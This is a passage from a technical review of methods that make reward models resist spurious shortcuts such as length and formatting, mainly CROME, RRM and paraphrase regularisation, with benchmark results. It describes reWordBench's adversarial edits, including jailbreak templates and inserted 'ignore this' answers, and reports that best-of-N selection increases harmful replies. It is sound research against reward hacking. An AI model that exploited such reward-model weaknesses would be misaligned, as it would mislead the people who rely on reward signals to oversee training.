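CROME filters with RRM's 0.2 rule. For example, it keeps the tie between the full table and the emptied one under the serial-communication question if an ordinary reward model gives the full table an 85% chance of winning, but drops it if the chance is 60%. Generation expands the dataset to about 21 times its original size, and verification and filtering then cut it to about 3.5 times the original.

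### The combined loss

CROME trains on everything at once with a loss that has two terms:

L = Σ −log σ(Δ_wl) + λ Σ −½ [log σ(Δ_12) + log σ(−Δ_12)]

The first sum runs over the original preference pairs and the rewritten ones, and Δ_wl is the winner's score minus the loser's. This is the ordinary reward-model loss. The second sum runs over the ties, and Δ_12 is the difference between the two tied answers' scores. The constant λ sets how much the ties count, and Srivastava and colleagues set it to 1. (Their printed formula has a minus sign before the second term, which would reward large gaps between tied answers. This must be a slip, since their text says the aim is to bring Δ_12 close to zero.)

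For a single tie, the second term is the average loss over the two possible labels. Moya and colleagues draw one of those labels at random, which gives the same loss on average, so their linear analysis of ties also applies to this term.

CROME's best results come from a pairwise model, which reads both answers together and outputs the probability that the first is better. This model averaged 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM trained on the same source data and 81.2% for an ordinary model. With the more common design, which scores each answer separately, CROME averaged 85.5%, RRM 83.5% and the ordinary model 79.1%, so CROME's lead over RRM was 2.0 points instead of 5.3. Pairwise RRM still scored only 82.6% when given 50% more examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the larger lead.

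### What has to be true

CROME can remove an unnamed shortcut if its criteria are right, its rewrites change little else, and the indifference it trains on irrelevant questions carries over to relevant ones.

The quality of the criteria depends on the oracle. If the oracle lists politeness for a question where politeness makes no difference, the rewritten pairs will train the reward model to value politeness. Srivastava and colleagues compared the lists from Gemini 2.0 Flash with those from Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model, on 50 questions. On average, about 3.5 to 3.7 of the five criteria matched, depending on which language model did the matching. This is decent agreement, but both models could list the same wrong criterion.

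The rewrites also change other things. In the climate example, the more accurate version of the rejected answer drops the reference to the missing Table 1, which falls under clarity in the oracle's own list, yet the rewrite passed verification. Srivastava and colleagues checked the whole dataset for two known side effects. Differences in length were smaller in the rewritten pairs than in the originals, and improving an answer did not make it more sycophantic, according to ratings by GPT-4.1 mini.

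Checks like these work only for features that somebody has named. The design partly guards against unnamed side effects because the oracle writes both the improved answers, which win, and the worsened answers, which lose. Its habits of style should therefore appear about equally on both sides. Filtering could upset this balance, for example if it removes more of the worsened answers because they are easier to recognise.

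### Whether indifference carries over to relevant questions

The full and emptied climate tables, paired under the serial-communication question, differ in length and in how much they explain about the climate. The tie label is the same for both differences, although the reward model should learn to ignore length under every question and climate information only when the question is about something else.

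Completeness depends on the question, so both answers have none of it here, and they differ only in features such as length. A linear model can equalise their scores only by lowering its weights on those features, and this change carries over to every question because the weights are the same for all of them.

A neural network could instead learn to score answers equally only when they don't fit the question. Let S be an answer's length, and let r be 1 if the answer fits the question and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the score includes aS + b(r × S). Length then has a weight of a + b when the answer fits, but only a in the ties, where r is 0.

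A model with a = 0.5 and b = 0 and one with a = 0 and b = 0.5 both give half a point per unit of length to answers that fit their question, so they fit the preference pairs equally well. For tied answers one unit apart in length, the first model has a loss of 0.72 and the second has the minimum of 0.69. The ties only include answers that don't fit their question, so training could minimise the loss on every tie by moving the length preference from a to b. The model would still favour longer answers when they fit the question.

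This is an inference from how the pairs are built, and nobody has shown that CROME models behave this way. But Srivastava and colleagues describe the intended lesson similarly. They write that if a model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, the ties teach it to limit that reward to answers that suit the question. A model that learned exactly this would still reward bullet points in every relevant answer.

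There are reasons to expect at least some carry-over. The filter finds ties to keep only because the ordinary model already prefers some off-topic answers to others, so part of its preference doesn't depend on relevance. Weakening that preference may be easier than building one that depends on relevance, especially in a single pass through the data. But a language model can easily detect whether an answer is on topic, and the original preference pairs keep rewarding length on relevant questions throughout training.

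The rewritten pairs also help because they keep their original questions. The less concise version of the climate answer is padded with filler and loses to the shorter original, which directly lowers a + b. This helps only with features that the rewrites happen to change, and some rewrites have the opposite effect, as the emptied table does for length.

A direct test would measure how much a reward model favours bullet points under fitting and unfitting questions, before and after training on ties. The closest evidence in the CROME paper is a comparison between the full method and a version that has rewritten pairs but no ties. Adding the ties increased the lead over RRM from 3.5 to 5.4 points on RewardBench, but reduced it from 9.2 to 8.1 points on reWordBench. If training on ties taught the model to ignore shortcuts broadly, it should have helped on reWordBench, where the answers are relevant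 and the edits shouldn't matter. The drop of about one point is too small to show that ties do harm, but the result gives no evidence that they taught the model to ignore those edits. CROME's 83% accuracy on pairs with a shorter correct answer isn't clear evidence either, because that figure is for the full method and the rewritten pairs could be responsible.

### The theorem in the 2025 version

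The June 2025 version of the paper includes a theorem about the rewritten pairs. Srivastava and colleagues assume k quality features and ℓ shortcuts, each with a value of +1 or −1. The true reward is a weighted sum of single quality features and products of two quality features, and most of the weights are zero. The learned reward can also use the shortcuts and products of two features that include a shortcut. With five quality features and 100 shortcuts, the learned reward has 5,565 possible weights, and at most 15 of them should be nonzero.

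The theorem also assumes perfect interventions, meaning that each rewrite flips one quality feature and leaves the other quality features and every shortcut unchanged. A shortcut then never differs within a pair, so its weight has no effect on how well the model fits. The theorem's estimation method, a form of the lasso, chooses the weights with the smallest total absolute size that reproduce the reward differences exactly. A nonzero weight on a shortcut would only add to that total, so the method sets it to zero. Products of a quality feature and a shortcut still vary within a pair, but flipping one quality feature at a time keeps their correlations with other terms low.

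With high probability, the error in the estimated weights is then at most

c · ‖θ_rest‖₁ · (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m)),

where m is the number of rewritten pairs, c is a constant, and ‖θ_rest‖₁ is the total absolute size of the true weights after setting aside a few of the largest. The number of shortcuts appears only inside a logarithm. With five quality features, going from 100 shortcuts to 10,000 means that about twice as many rewrites are needed to keep the last term the same. This is the formal version of the claim that a method can cope with a vast number of shortcuts without a list of them.

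The guarantee is much weaker than it looks. The proof sets aside fewer than k/80 of the weights, where k is the number of quality features, so it sets aside none unless there are more than 80 features. With CROME's five criteria, the bound is at least 4.5 times the total size of the true weights, so estimating every weight as zero would also meet it.

The theorem also leaves out the ties and the original preference pairs, which are where shortcuts gain their weight. It assumes that rewrites never alter a shortcut, but elsewhere in the paper Srivastava and colleagues note that making an answer clearer can change its length.

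The ICLR version drops the theorem and its proof. It keeps a remark that the error is zero at best and at worst grows in proportion to the number of quality features, but omits the assumptions behind it. The abstract now describes CROME as "inspired by" a causal model instead of "grounded in" one. Srivastava and colleagues list formal guarantees of invariance to shortcuts as future work.

### Changing the criteria and the rewriting model

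To test whether the criteria matter, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the oracle's lists with one fixed list for all questions: emoji, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.6 points lower than with the usual criteria, and the gap was largest on Safety (7.4 points) and Chat Hard (7.1 points). So CROME's gain depends on what the rewrites change, not just on having extra synthetic pairs. But the fixed list differs from the usual ones both because it is the same for every question and because it consists mostly of shortcuts. A fixed list of real quality features, such as accuracy and relevance, would show how much tailoring the criteria to each question helps.

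CROME still beat RRM on average, but by less, when a weaker oracle, Gemma 3 27B, chose the criteria and wrote the new answers. Its RewardBench average fell from 87.8% to 85.2%, which halved its lead over RRM, and on Chat Hard it scored below RRM, at 68.8% against 72.0%. Its lead on reWordBench shrank from 8.4 points to 3.2. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that the gains come from the causal framework and grow with better oracles, though more than half of the reWordBench lead depended on the stronger oracle.

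CROME might simply be copying the oracle's judgment into a smaller model. To check, Srivastava and colleagues had each oracle judge the RewardBench pairs itself:

| Oracle | Oracle as judge | CROME model trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.0% | 85.2% |

Both CROME models beat their oracles on average, which rules out pure copying. But the oracles judged without criteria or special prompting, and the CROME models had also learned from 60,000 preference pairs. A closer comparison would have the oracle list its criteria for each question before judging.

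The Safety scores look more like the result of copying the oracle. An ordinary reward model scored about 77%, Gemini scored 86.3%, and the CROME model trained with Gemini as its oracle scored 87.0%. With Gemma as the oracle, the CROME model scored 83.5%, below Gemma's own 86.1%. CROME also had its largest lead over RRM on Safety, at 12.4 points in the main comparison. Much of that lead may therefore come from the oracle's existing ability to recognize safe answers.

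## Tests on text edits that were absent from training

Researchers can check whether protection extends to unseen shortcuts by leaving one kind of edit out of training and then testing the reward model on text with that edit. Most evidence of this kind comes from reWordBench, the edited version of RewardBench. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used it to measure how easily leading reward models change their rankings, and to test a reward model they had trained only on paraphrases. Srivastava and colleagues later compared CROME with RRM on their own copy of the benchmark.

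### The 28 edits

Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. The 28 edits in reWordBench should all leave the better answer better. They fall into three families:

- Nine controlled edits follow fixed templates. They put quotation marks around the text, for example, append a random Twitter handle, or encode the prompt in a simple letter-shift cipher. Two of them paste the better answer into the prompt with an instruction to ignore it.
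- Ten naturalistic edits imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases, typos, a missing word, look-alike characters from other alphabets, and translation into Spanish and back.
- Nine targeted edits apply only to Python code, mathematics or safety. Four of these add jailbreak templates to harmful requests, where the refusal should still win.

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model ranks the better answer higher. Robustness is measured by how much accuracy drops after the edit, counting only the items that the edit applies to. Wu and colleagues compare rankings instead of raw scores because an edit may justifiably lower a score. For example, wrapping an answer in quotation marks makes it slightly worse, but if both answers have them, the order should stay the same.

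The tests covered ten of the top reward models on RewardBench as of December 2024. The table shows seven of the edits for one widely used model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Edit | Skywork before | Skywork after | Change across the ten models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handle appended | 92% | 90% | −2 to +9 |
| Letter deleted in 30% of words | 91% | 88% | −11 to +5 |
| Better answer pasted above the prompt | 91% | 82% | −43 to −3 |
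| Prompt in a 13-letter shift cipher | 91% | 66% | −64 to −5 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 95% | 73% | −23 to +1 |
| "Bad" comments on better code, "good" on worse | 93% | 22% | −86 to −35 |
| Other answer's code appended | 93% | 15% | −78 to −17 |

Plain paraphrasing lowered the same model's score from 91% to 75%. The jailbreak templates barely affected some models, but two of them lowered one model's score from 91% to about 10%. Of the seven conventional reward models, the one that scored best on the original items lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits, so the original benchmark is also an unreliable guide to which model is best.

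### Most of the edits do not favour either answer

Most reWordBench edits make the same kind of change to both answers or change only the prompt. If a linear model gave a bonus for Twitter handles, both edited answers would get it and their ranking would not change. Rankings change only when the edit interacts with the rest of the text. A reward model could therefore pass the Twitter-handle test and still score answers much higher for containing Twitter handles.

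Three of the 28 edits, all targeted edits, treat the two answers differently. One adds the misleading code comments. Another appends each code answer to the other, after a "return" statement, so that the added code never runs. The third, the format swap, reverses an accidental correlation in RewardBench's mathematics items, where the correct answer is always in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always follows a Markdown heading. The format swap is the closest reWordBench comes to testing a shortcut like the journal citations in the earlier example.

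### Training on paraphrases alone

Wu and colleagues reason that nobody can list every way in which a reward model's input might become unusual, so they train on one general kind of edit and test whether the benefit spreads. Their training data is HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations in which each answer has human quality scores. Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrases every answer y into a version ỹ. For a prompt x and a human score s, training minimises the average of

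(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))².

The first term fits the human score. The second penalises any difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase, with α set to 10.

An answer and its paraphrase are in effect a neutral pair. When the score difference Δ is small, CROME's tie loss is approximately log 2 + Δ²/8, so both methods penalize the squared difference. But CROME's neutral pairs use irrelevant questions, which leaves doubt about whether the indifference carries over to relevant ones. A paraphrase keeps its original prompt, so the model learns indifference between two relevant answers directly.

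The table compares the regularised model with a standard one trained on the same data. Each cell gives the standard model first.

| RewardBench split | Accuracy before edits | Accuracy after edits | Drop on paraphrases | Drop on other edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5% | 78.3 → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 66.4% | 54.1 → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 78.9% | 75.3 → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
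| Reasoning | 86.6 → 84.9% | 65.9 → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

The last column shows the main result. Training on paraphrases nearly halved the drop on other edits in both chat splits and reduced it by about a quarter in Reasoning. Some of these edits, such as letter-shift ciphers and misleading code comments, would not appear in any paraphrase, so they reach the third degree of novelty, at least relative to the added pairs. Others, such as back-translation, are new variants of rewording and reach only the second degree.

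The drop in accuracy can shrink because accuracy after the edits rises or because accuracy before them falls. In Chat Hard, the total drop went from 16.6 to 8.7 points, and slightly more than half of that improvement came from lower accuracy before the edits. In Safety, all of the improvement did, since the regularised model was less accurate both before and after the edits. Wu and colleagues suggest that it was less accurate there because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety data. Accuracy after the edits is a fairer measure of the benefit, and it rose by 3 to 4 points in the three splits other than Safety.

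Part of these gains comes from the extra data. A control run used the paraphrases as ordinary additional training examples, with the same human scores and no penalty for score differences. Its accuracy after the edits was 80.8% in Chat, 54.6% in Chat Hard and 67.0% in Reasoning, all between those of the standard and regularised models.

In Chat Hard and Reasoning, there was little or no improvement on paraphrases, while the accuracy drop on other edits shrank by 5 to 8 points. This is odd, because a model that had learned to ignore wording and then applied that to other edits should have improved most on paraphrases. Perhaps the penalty makes the model less sensitive to fine detail of every kind, including useful detail, which would also explain the loss of accuracy on unedited text. The published results can't settle this, because they mostly combine the other edits into one figure. The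 exception is the edit that pastes the better answer above the prompt, where the drop shrank as α increased.

The regularised model was also better for choosing answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, or supplied such picks for fine-tuning, a language-model judge preferred the regularised model's results in up to 59% of cases. In a smaller sample where the two answers differed by at most three tokens, the regularised model won between 52% and 58% of comparisons.

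### CROME against RRM, edit by edit

The original reWordBench data was not public when Srivastava and colleagues did their work, so they contacted its authors and rebuilt it from the paper's instructions, using OpenAI models for steps such as paraphrasing. Their charts show 23 edits, apparently because they group typos and similar small changes together. Wu and colleagues' scores are therefore not directly comparable with theirs. The scores on the rebuilt benchmark all come from CROME's developers, and there is no known independent replication.

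With Gemma-2-9B-IT as the pairwise model, CROME averaged 73.1% across the 23 edits and RRM averaged 63.9%. CROME scored higher on 21 of the edits, and its average lead was 9.1 points. That lead comes from a single comparison, and a table elsewhere in the paper, which uses averages over three training runs for RewardBench, lists a reWordBench lead of 8.0 points.

The gains are very uneven. The sums here are this report's own, based on the gains printed in the paper's chart. The 23 gains total 210.3 points, which confirms the average of 9.1. Three of the jailbreak templates (with gains of 50.7, 50.1 and 28.0 points) and the format swap (24.5) account for 153.3 points, or 73% of the total. The other 19 edits average 3.0 points, including a loss of 31.1 points on appended code. The median gain is 5.6 points.

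CROME already led RRM by 5.3 points on unedited RewardBench, and its lead on a typical edit was about the same. Srivastava and colleagues also report how much accuracy each model loses as a percentage of its own RewardBench score, which is a better measure of robustness. CROME lost 19.8%, RRM 21.5% and the ordinary reward model 21.8%. Among models that score each answer separately, CROME lost 18.8%, the ordinary model 19.8% and RRM 20.8%. CROME is therefore more accurate than RRM on edited text, but only slightly less sensitive to the edits.

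### The pattern with other models

The paper has the same chart for three base models, each trained both as a pairwise model and as a Bradley–Terry (BT) model, which scores answers separately. The next table groups the edits. All numbers except the count are CROME's lead over RRM in points. The group averages are again calculated from the printed gains.

| Base model and type | Unedited RewardBench | All 23 edits | Edits improved | Format swap | Four jailbreak templates | Other 18 edits |
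|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | 5.3 | 9.1 | 21 | 24.5 | 32.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, BT | 2.0 | 3.9 | 15 | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | 1.1 | 3.0 | 16 | 15.2 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BT | 2.6 | 8.4 | 21 | 24.6 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | 4.5 | 5.0 | 19 | 13.7 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, BT | 5.5 | 5.4 | 18 | 18.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

(For Gemma-2-9B with BT training, the chart prints an average of 5.2, but its own bars average 3.9.)

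CROME leads on average in all six cases, but its jailbreak gains vary widely between templates. With the pairwise Qwen model, it gained 20.6 points on one template and lost between 4.5 and 9.0 on the other three. These four templates are among 23 equally weighted edits, so the average depends heavily on a few safety results. CROME's oracle can already recognise safe answers, so it is most likely to have helped on these results. With the weaker oracle, Gemma 3 27B, two jailbreak templates accounted for more than half of the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model's total gain.

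On the other 18 edits, CROME's lead was smaller than on unedited text in all four Gemma cases and larger in both Qwen cases. This comparison is rough because many edits apply to only part of RewardBench, but it gives no consistent sign that training on CROME's pairs makes a reward model less sensitive to typos, ciphers or stray symbols.

The format swap is more promising because it does test a preference for one format over another, and CROME gained at least 13.7 points on it in every case. Better mathematical judgment could also explain the gain, since a model that can follow the solution needs the format less. But CROME did worse than RRM on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, a newer and harder version of the benchmark, so it seems more likely that CROME relies less on format. It is unclear whether this shortcut was absent from training, because CROME's neutral pairs combine existing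 answers of many kinds, some of which may have contained boxed results or Markdown headings.

CROME's lead was not consistent on the other two edits that treat the answers differently. On misleading code comments, it ranged from −10.7 to +10.1 points and averaged less than one point. On appended code, it ranged from −31.1 points with the pairwise Gemma-2-9B model to +19.8 with the pairwise Qwen model. The paper doesn't explain the 31.1-point loss, but it probably isn't a general effect of CROME's training pairs, because it nearly vanished when the same base model scored answers separately.

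### Other tests without selection

On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset behind its training data, CROME scored slightly below RRM, at 74.0% against 75.2%. Its advantage appears only on other benchmarks. RRM may have relied more on shortcuts that hold within UltraFeedback. This would match the linear theory, in which training with tied pairs fits the original data slightly less well but gives better results after a shift. CROME's oracle could also have taught it standards that suit RewardBench better than UltraFeedback's labels do.

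CROME's clearest gain over RRM is on length. On RewardBench pairs where the correct answer is shorter, CROME got 83% right and RRM got 68.6%. When the correct answer is shorter by at least 100 tokens, CROME got 83.2% and RRM got 67.7%. CROME's accuracy on these pairs is about 5 points below its overall RewardBench average, while RRM's is about 14 points below its own. Length is a covered shortcut, so this is evidence at the first degree only.

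As on RewardBench, the amount of training data doesn't explain CROME's lead on reWordBench. RRM's score rose only from 63.9% to 64.5% with 50% more training examples, while CROME still scored 73.7% with a third fewer. The smaller training set lowered CROME's RewardBench score by about 2 points.

The quality of the original preference data matters more. Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20,000 examples from Skywork, a more carefully selected preference dataset:

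| Trained on Skywork data | RewardBench (mean of four splits) | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 85.4% | 76.4% |
| RRM | 88.6% | 79.7% |
| CROME | 90.4% | 81.6% |

CROME's lead over RRM shrinks to 1.9 points on reWordBench, and nearly all of that lead exists without the edits, since it is 1.8 points on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the ordinary model trained on Skywork data also beat the 73.1% scored by the CROME model trained on UltraFeedback. In these experiments, better preference data improved accuracy on edited text more than CROME's constructed pairs did.

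On RewardBench 2, CROME scored 63.6% overall, RRM 62.0% and the ordinary model 58.0%. CROME led RRM by 9 points on both factuality and safety, but it did worse than both other models on precise instruction following (31.9% against RRM's 37.5%) and mathematics (61.8% against RRM's 66.1%). It may have done worse on precise instructions because a reward model that has learned to ignore length and layout will miss real errors when the prompt asks for a particular length or layout. RewardBench 2 uses new prompts and answers but doesn't isolate any shortcut, so it doesn't fit neatly into the four degrees.

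### Results under selection

CROME's developers also ran a best-of-N test, in which Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote N answers to each of 2,985 RewardBench prompts. The pairwise reward model compared the answers in random order, keeping the winner of each comparison, and GPT-4 then compared the final picks.

At N = 4, GPT-4 preferred CROME's pick to RRM's in 28.0% of cases and RRM's in 14.1%, with ties in the rest. At N = 32, the figures were 45.5% and 22.0%. Ties become rarer because the two reward models less often choose equivalent answers, but the ratio of CROME wins to RRM wins stays near two to one as selection becomes stronger. CROME also beat the ordinary reward model by about two to one, so RRM's training pairs appear to have added little here.

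A relative win rate can't show whether selection is making the answers worse. The safety test can, because it measures the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful reply. These are the results on WildGuardTest, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, with a separate classifier judging the replies:

| N | Ordinary reward model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
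| 4 | 36.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 39.3% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Srivastava and colleagues emphasise CROME's lead over RRM, which grows from 0.3 points at N = 2 to 2.3 points at N = 32. All three models refused harmless prompts about equally often, so CROME was not just choosing more refusals everywhere. But the rate of harmful replies rises with N for every model, which means that all three favour harmful replies on balance on these prompts. The rate would stay roughly level if a reward model's choices were unrelated to harm, and would fall if it favoured safe replies. CROME scored 87% on RewardBench's Safety split, yet its rise from N = 2 to N = 32 is only about a fifth smaller than RRM's.

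This test reaches the fourth degree, but it applies only mild optimization pressure because best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. Nobody has identified which features of the harmful replies raised their scores, so the shortcut behind the increase may or may not have appeared in training.

The results for length are similar when the reward models are used to train a policy. Srivastava and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-IT with three rounds of DPO. In each round, they sampled four answers per prompt and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair. They then measured win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, with and without a correction for length. They also compared against ODIN, an older method that learns separate scores for length and quality.

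| Reward model | Win rate | Length-corrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.7% | 52.4% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 38.5% | 41.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 79.6% | 56.2% | 3,774 |
| CROME | 78.5% | 59.9% | 3,445 |

CROME has the best corrected win rate, 3.7 points above RRM. But its policy's answers are only 4% shorter than those from the ordinary reward model's policy, and the correction still removes 18.6 points of its win rate. A reward model that does well on pairs with a short correct answer can evidently still push a policy towards long answers. ODIN, which explicitly targets length, cut answer length by about half but had a much lower corrected win rate.

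### Other tests from 2026

Several newer methods are presented as protecting against shortcuts that nobody specified, but their tests rarely distinguish shortcuts that nobody named from shortcuts that training didn't cover. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) makes small rule-based edits to the chosen answer during training, removing formatting, wordiness or stock phrases. If the edits strongly change the model's preference, that pair of answers counts for less in the loss, down to a tenth of its normal weight. On the RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer has the richer style, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8% to 54.4% with an 8-billion-parameter one. RM-Bench varies length and Markdown, which are among the features that the edits removed, so these gains are on shortcuts that training had already covered.

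*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) compares a method that is not given the shortcut in advance with two that are. The shortcuts are answer length and sycophantic phrasing, and the first method was more robust. This is a fair test of whether a developer has to name the shortcut, but weaker evidence about shortcuts that training never varied.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closer to separating training from testing. It extracts six suspected shortcuts from 50 answer pairs scored by one reward model, fine-tunes reward models to resist them, and tests the models on two separate bias benchmarks. All three reward models improved, and the paper includes a control with an equal amount of general preference data. The improvement is evidence about unseen shortcuts only where the benchmarks contain biases other than those six.

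*RM-Distiller* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without naming any bias and without neutral pairs. A larger language model repairs each rejected answer with as few changes as possible, and the repaired version becomes the chosen answer. For example, in a one-line answer about Python lists, it changes only a wrong index. The two answers in a pair then hardly differ in length or style, so the reward model has little chance to learn to give weight to either. Neutral pairs, by contrast, lower a weight that the reward model has learned from other data.

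On EvalBiasBench, a test of known judging biases, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 57.5% with GPT-4o as the larger model, and from 47.5% to 63.8% with Qwen3-14B. Zhou and colleagues did not deliberately vary these biases in the training pairs, so the improvement extends beyond the shortcuts they targeted. But they also changed the loss and added a second training objective, and they don't report how much of the gain came from the repaired pairs. And 57.5% is only slightly better than guessing, so most of that improvement came from no longer favoring the biased answer.

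## Whether a wider range of neutral pairs helps

CROME's developers expected the breadth and nature of the neutral pairs to affect how far the protection extends. "Breadth" could mean the number of neutral pairs, their range (how many features vary within them) or their contrast (how far each feature differs between the two answers). Adding a million nearly identical neutral pairs increases their number but not their range or contrast.

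### Number, range and contrast

In the linear theory, ties penalize the shortcut weights by Σ_tie multiplied by the ratio of ties to ordinary pairs. Doubling the number of ties therefore doubles the penalty, while doubling every difference within the ties quadruples it, because each entry in Σ_tie is an average product of two differences. As long as the score gaps stay small, doubling the differences has the same effect as using four times as many ties.

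Constraining ten shortcut weights separately takes at least ten ties, but it also depends on the range of those ties. Even ten thousand aren't enough if they all vary length and bullet points in the same proportion.

A wider range can reduce the contrast. In the earlier example, ties made up a quarter of the data and varied one shortcut with variance 5, so at most 37.5% of the shortcut's weight remained. If there are ten shortcuts and each tie changes only one, the average variance per shortcut drops to 0.5, and up to 86% of the weight can remain by the same formula. If each tie instead changes all ten in independent combinations, each shortcut keeps its variance of 5 and the limit stays at 37.5%.

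This is the appeal of pairing answers across prompts, since two unrelated answers usually differ in many ways. But they also differ in content. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues say that their theory doesn't apply to RRM's ties because the two answers generally have different quality features, so the tie also changes the quality weights. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the answers' quality features are all close to zero under an unrelated question, but this is doubtful for features such as safety.

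### Five versions of CROME

Srivastava and colleagues made the most direct comparison of different neutral pairs. They trained five versions of CROME as pairwise models on Gemma-2-9B-IT. All five kept the rewritten pairs in which one answer wins, but their neutral pairs differed.

The standard version uses the irrelevant-question ties described earlier. These pairs can include any difference between two existing answers, but only where neither answer fits the question.

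Aligned-content ties keep the original question. The oracle rewrites the rejected answer to match the chosen answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style, and the rewrite and the chosen answer form a tie. For the climate question, it would add the missing explanations and leave the rest of the wording alone. In another form of this tie, the oracle repairs an answer it had deliberately made worse, and the repaired answer ties with the original. The repaired and original answers should differ mainly in traces of the rewriting, such as a more formal tone.

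These ties can't vary a shortcut that changes along with the content. For example, if the added explanations make the rewrite as long as the chosen answer, the two no longer differ in length. Srivastava and colleagues also found that the oracle didn't match the content perfectly.

Paraphrase ties pair an answer with a reworded version of itself, much like the pairs Wu and colleagues used. The two versions differ in wording and sentence structure, but a paraphrase usually keeps roughly the same length and points, and it may accidentally change the meaning. Srivastava and colleagues add that paraphrasing doesn't produce the complex variation that occurs when a reward model is in use.

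The fourth version mixes irrelevant-question and aligned-content ties equally, and the fifth has no neutral pairs. The table shows each version's lead over RRM in points.

| Neutral pairs | RewardBench | Chat Hard split | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Aligned content | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
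| Irrelevant question and aligned content | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

The irrelevant-question ties that CROME uses are the best on RewardBench and the worst on reWordBench, where they do worse than no neutral pairs. This doesn't match the paper's claim that all the neutral variants outperform the version without them. Only the mixture does so on both benchmarks, as paraphrase and aligned-content ties do slightly worse than that version on RewardBench. On edited text, aligned-content ties beat irrelevant-question ties by 4.4 points, which also doesn't match the appendix's conclusion that rewritten pairs plus irrelevant-question ties give the most robust reward models.

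Training with irrelevant-question ties beats training with no ties on RewardBench almost entirely because of Chat Hard. On the other three splits, the two versions score within 0.3 points of each other. The three versions without irrelevant-question ties score 5 to 8 points below RRM on Chat Hard, close to the ordinary reward model. RRM also trains on answers taken from other prompts, so training on off-topic answers may explain the gain on this split. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to ignore style.

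On reWordBench, both kinds of tie that keep the original question beat the version without ties, though paraphrases do so by only 0.7 points. We would expect this if irrelevant-question ties mostly taught the model to be indifferent between off-topic answers, because the answers in reWordBench are relevant. But aligned-content ties also teach the model about quality, since each one shows that an answer with the chosen answer's content is equally good, even in a different style. Part of the 12.5-point lead could therefore come from better judgment of content.

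The mixture combines two kinds of variation, so it gives some evidence about whether a wider range helps. It scores above the average of its two ingredients, by 0.2 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on reWordBench. But it scores below the better ingredient on both benchmarks, so its results look more like a compromise between the two than a benefit from variety.

### How much this comparison can establish

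The comparison covers one base model and one type of reward model. CROME's average lead over RRM on reWordBench ranged from 3.0 to 9.1 points across the six combinations of base model and type described earlier, so the order of the five versions could easily change with another model. The paper also reports the standard version's lead on Gemma-2-9B-IT inconsistently, as 8.0, 8.1 and 9.1 points in different places. The version with irrelevant-question ties scored 1.1 points lower than the version with no ties, a difference about as large as that discrepancy. The version with aligned content scored 4.4 points higher than the one with irrelevant questions, which is harder to dismiss.

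Aligned content's average lead of 4.4 points could also come mostly from a few edits. Across 23 edits, that lead totals about 101 points, and two jailbreak templates alone contributed that much to standard CROME's lead over RRM. The published comparison of neutral pairs gives no results for individual edits, so it doesn't show how evenly the advantage is spread.

The five versions also don't separate the effect of a wider range of ties from the effects of how many ties there are and how much the answers in each tie differ. CROME's filter removes ties whose two answers an ordinary reward model already scores about equally. It probably removes a larger share of the paraphrase ties because an answer and its paraphrase are so similar, and this could leave fewer ties of that kind. A cleaner test would fix the number of ties and the size of each difference, increase only the number of features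 that vary, and measure reliance on a feature absent from every tie.

### Evidence from image recognition

Image researchers have run experiments closer to this design, because they can add a precise amount of a specific noise to a picture. Geirhos, Temme and colleagues trained networks on images with one kind of distortion and tested them on others (*Generalisation in Humans and Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). The networks beat people on the distortion they had trained on but generalised very poorly to the rest. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did not make a network robust to uniform noise, although the two look similar to a person. That is a failure at the second degree of novelty, a new variant of a known kind of edit.

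Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) later reported a more encouraging result in *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions*. They found that carefully tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise generalised well to corruptions the network had not seen. So training on a few kinds of change can sometimes protect against many others, and the strength of the noise matters as well as its variety.

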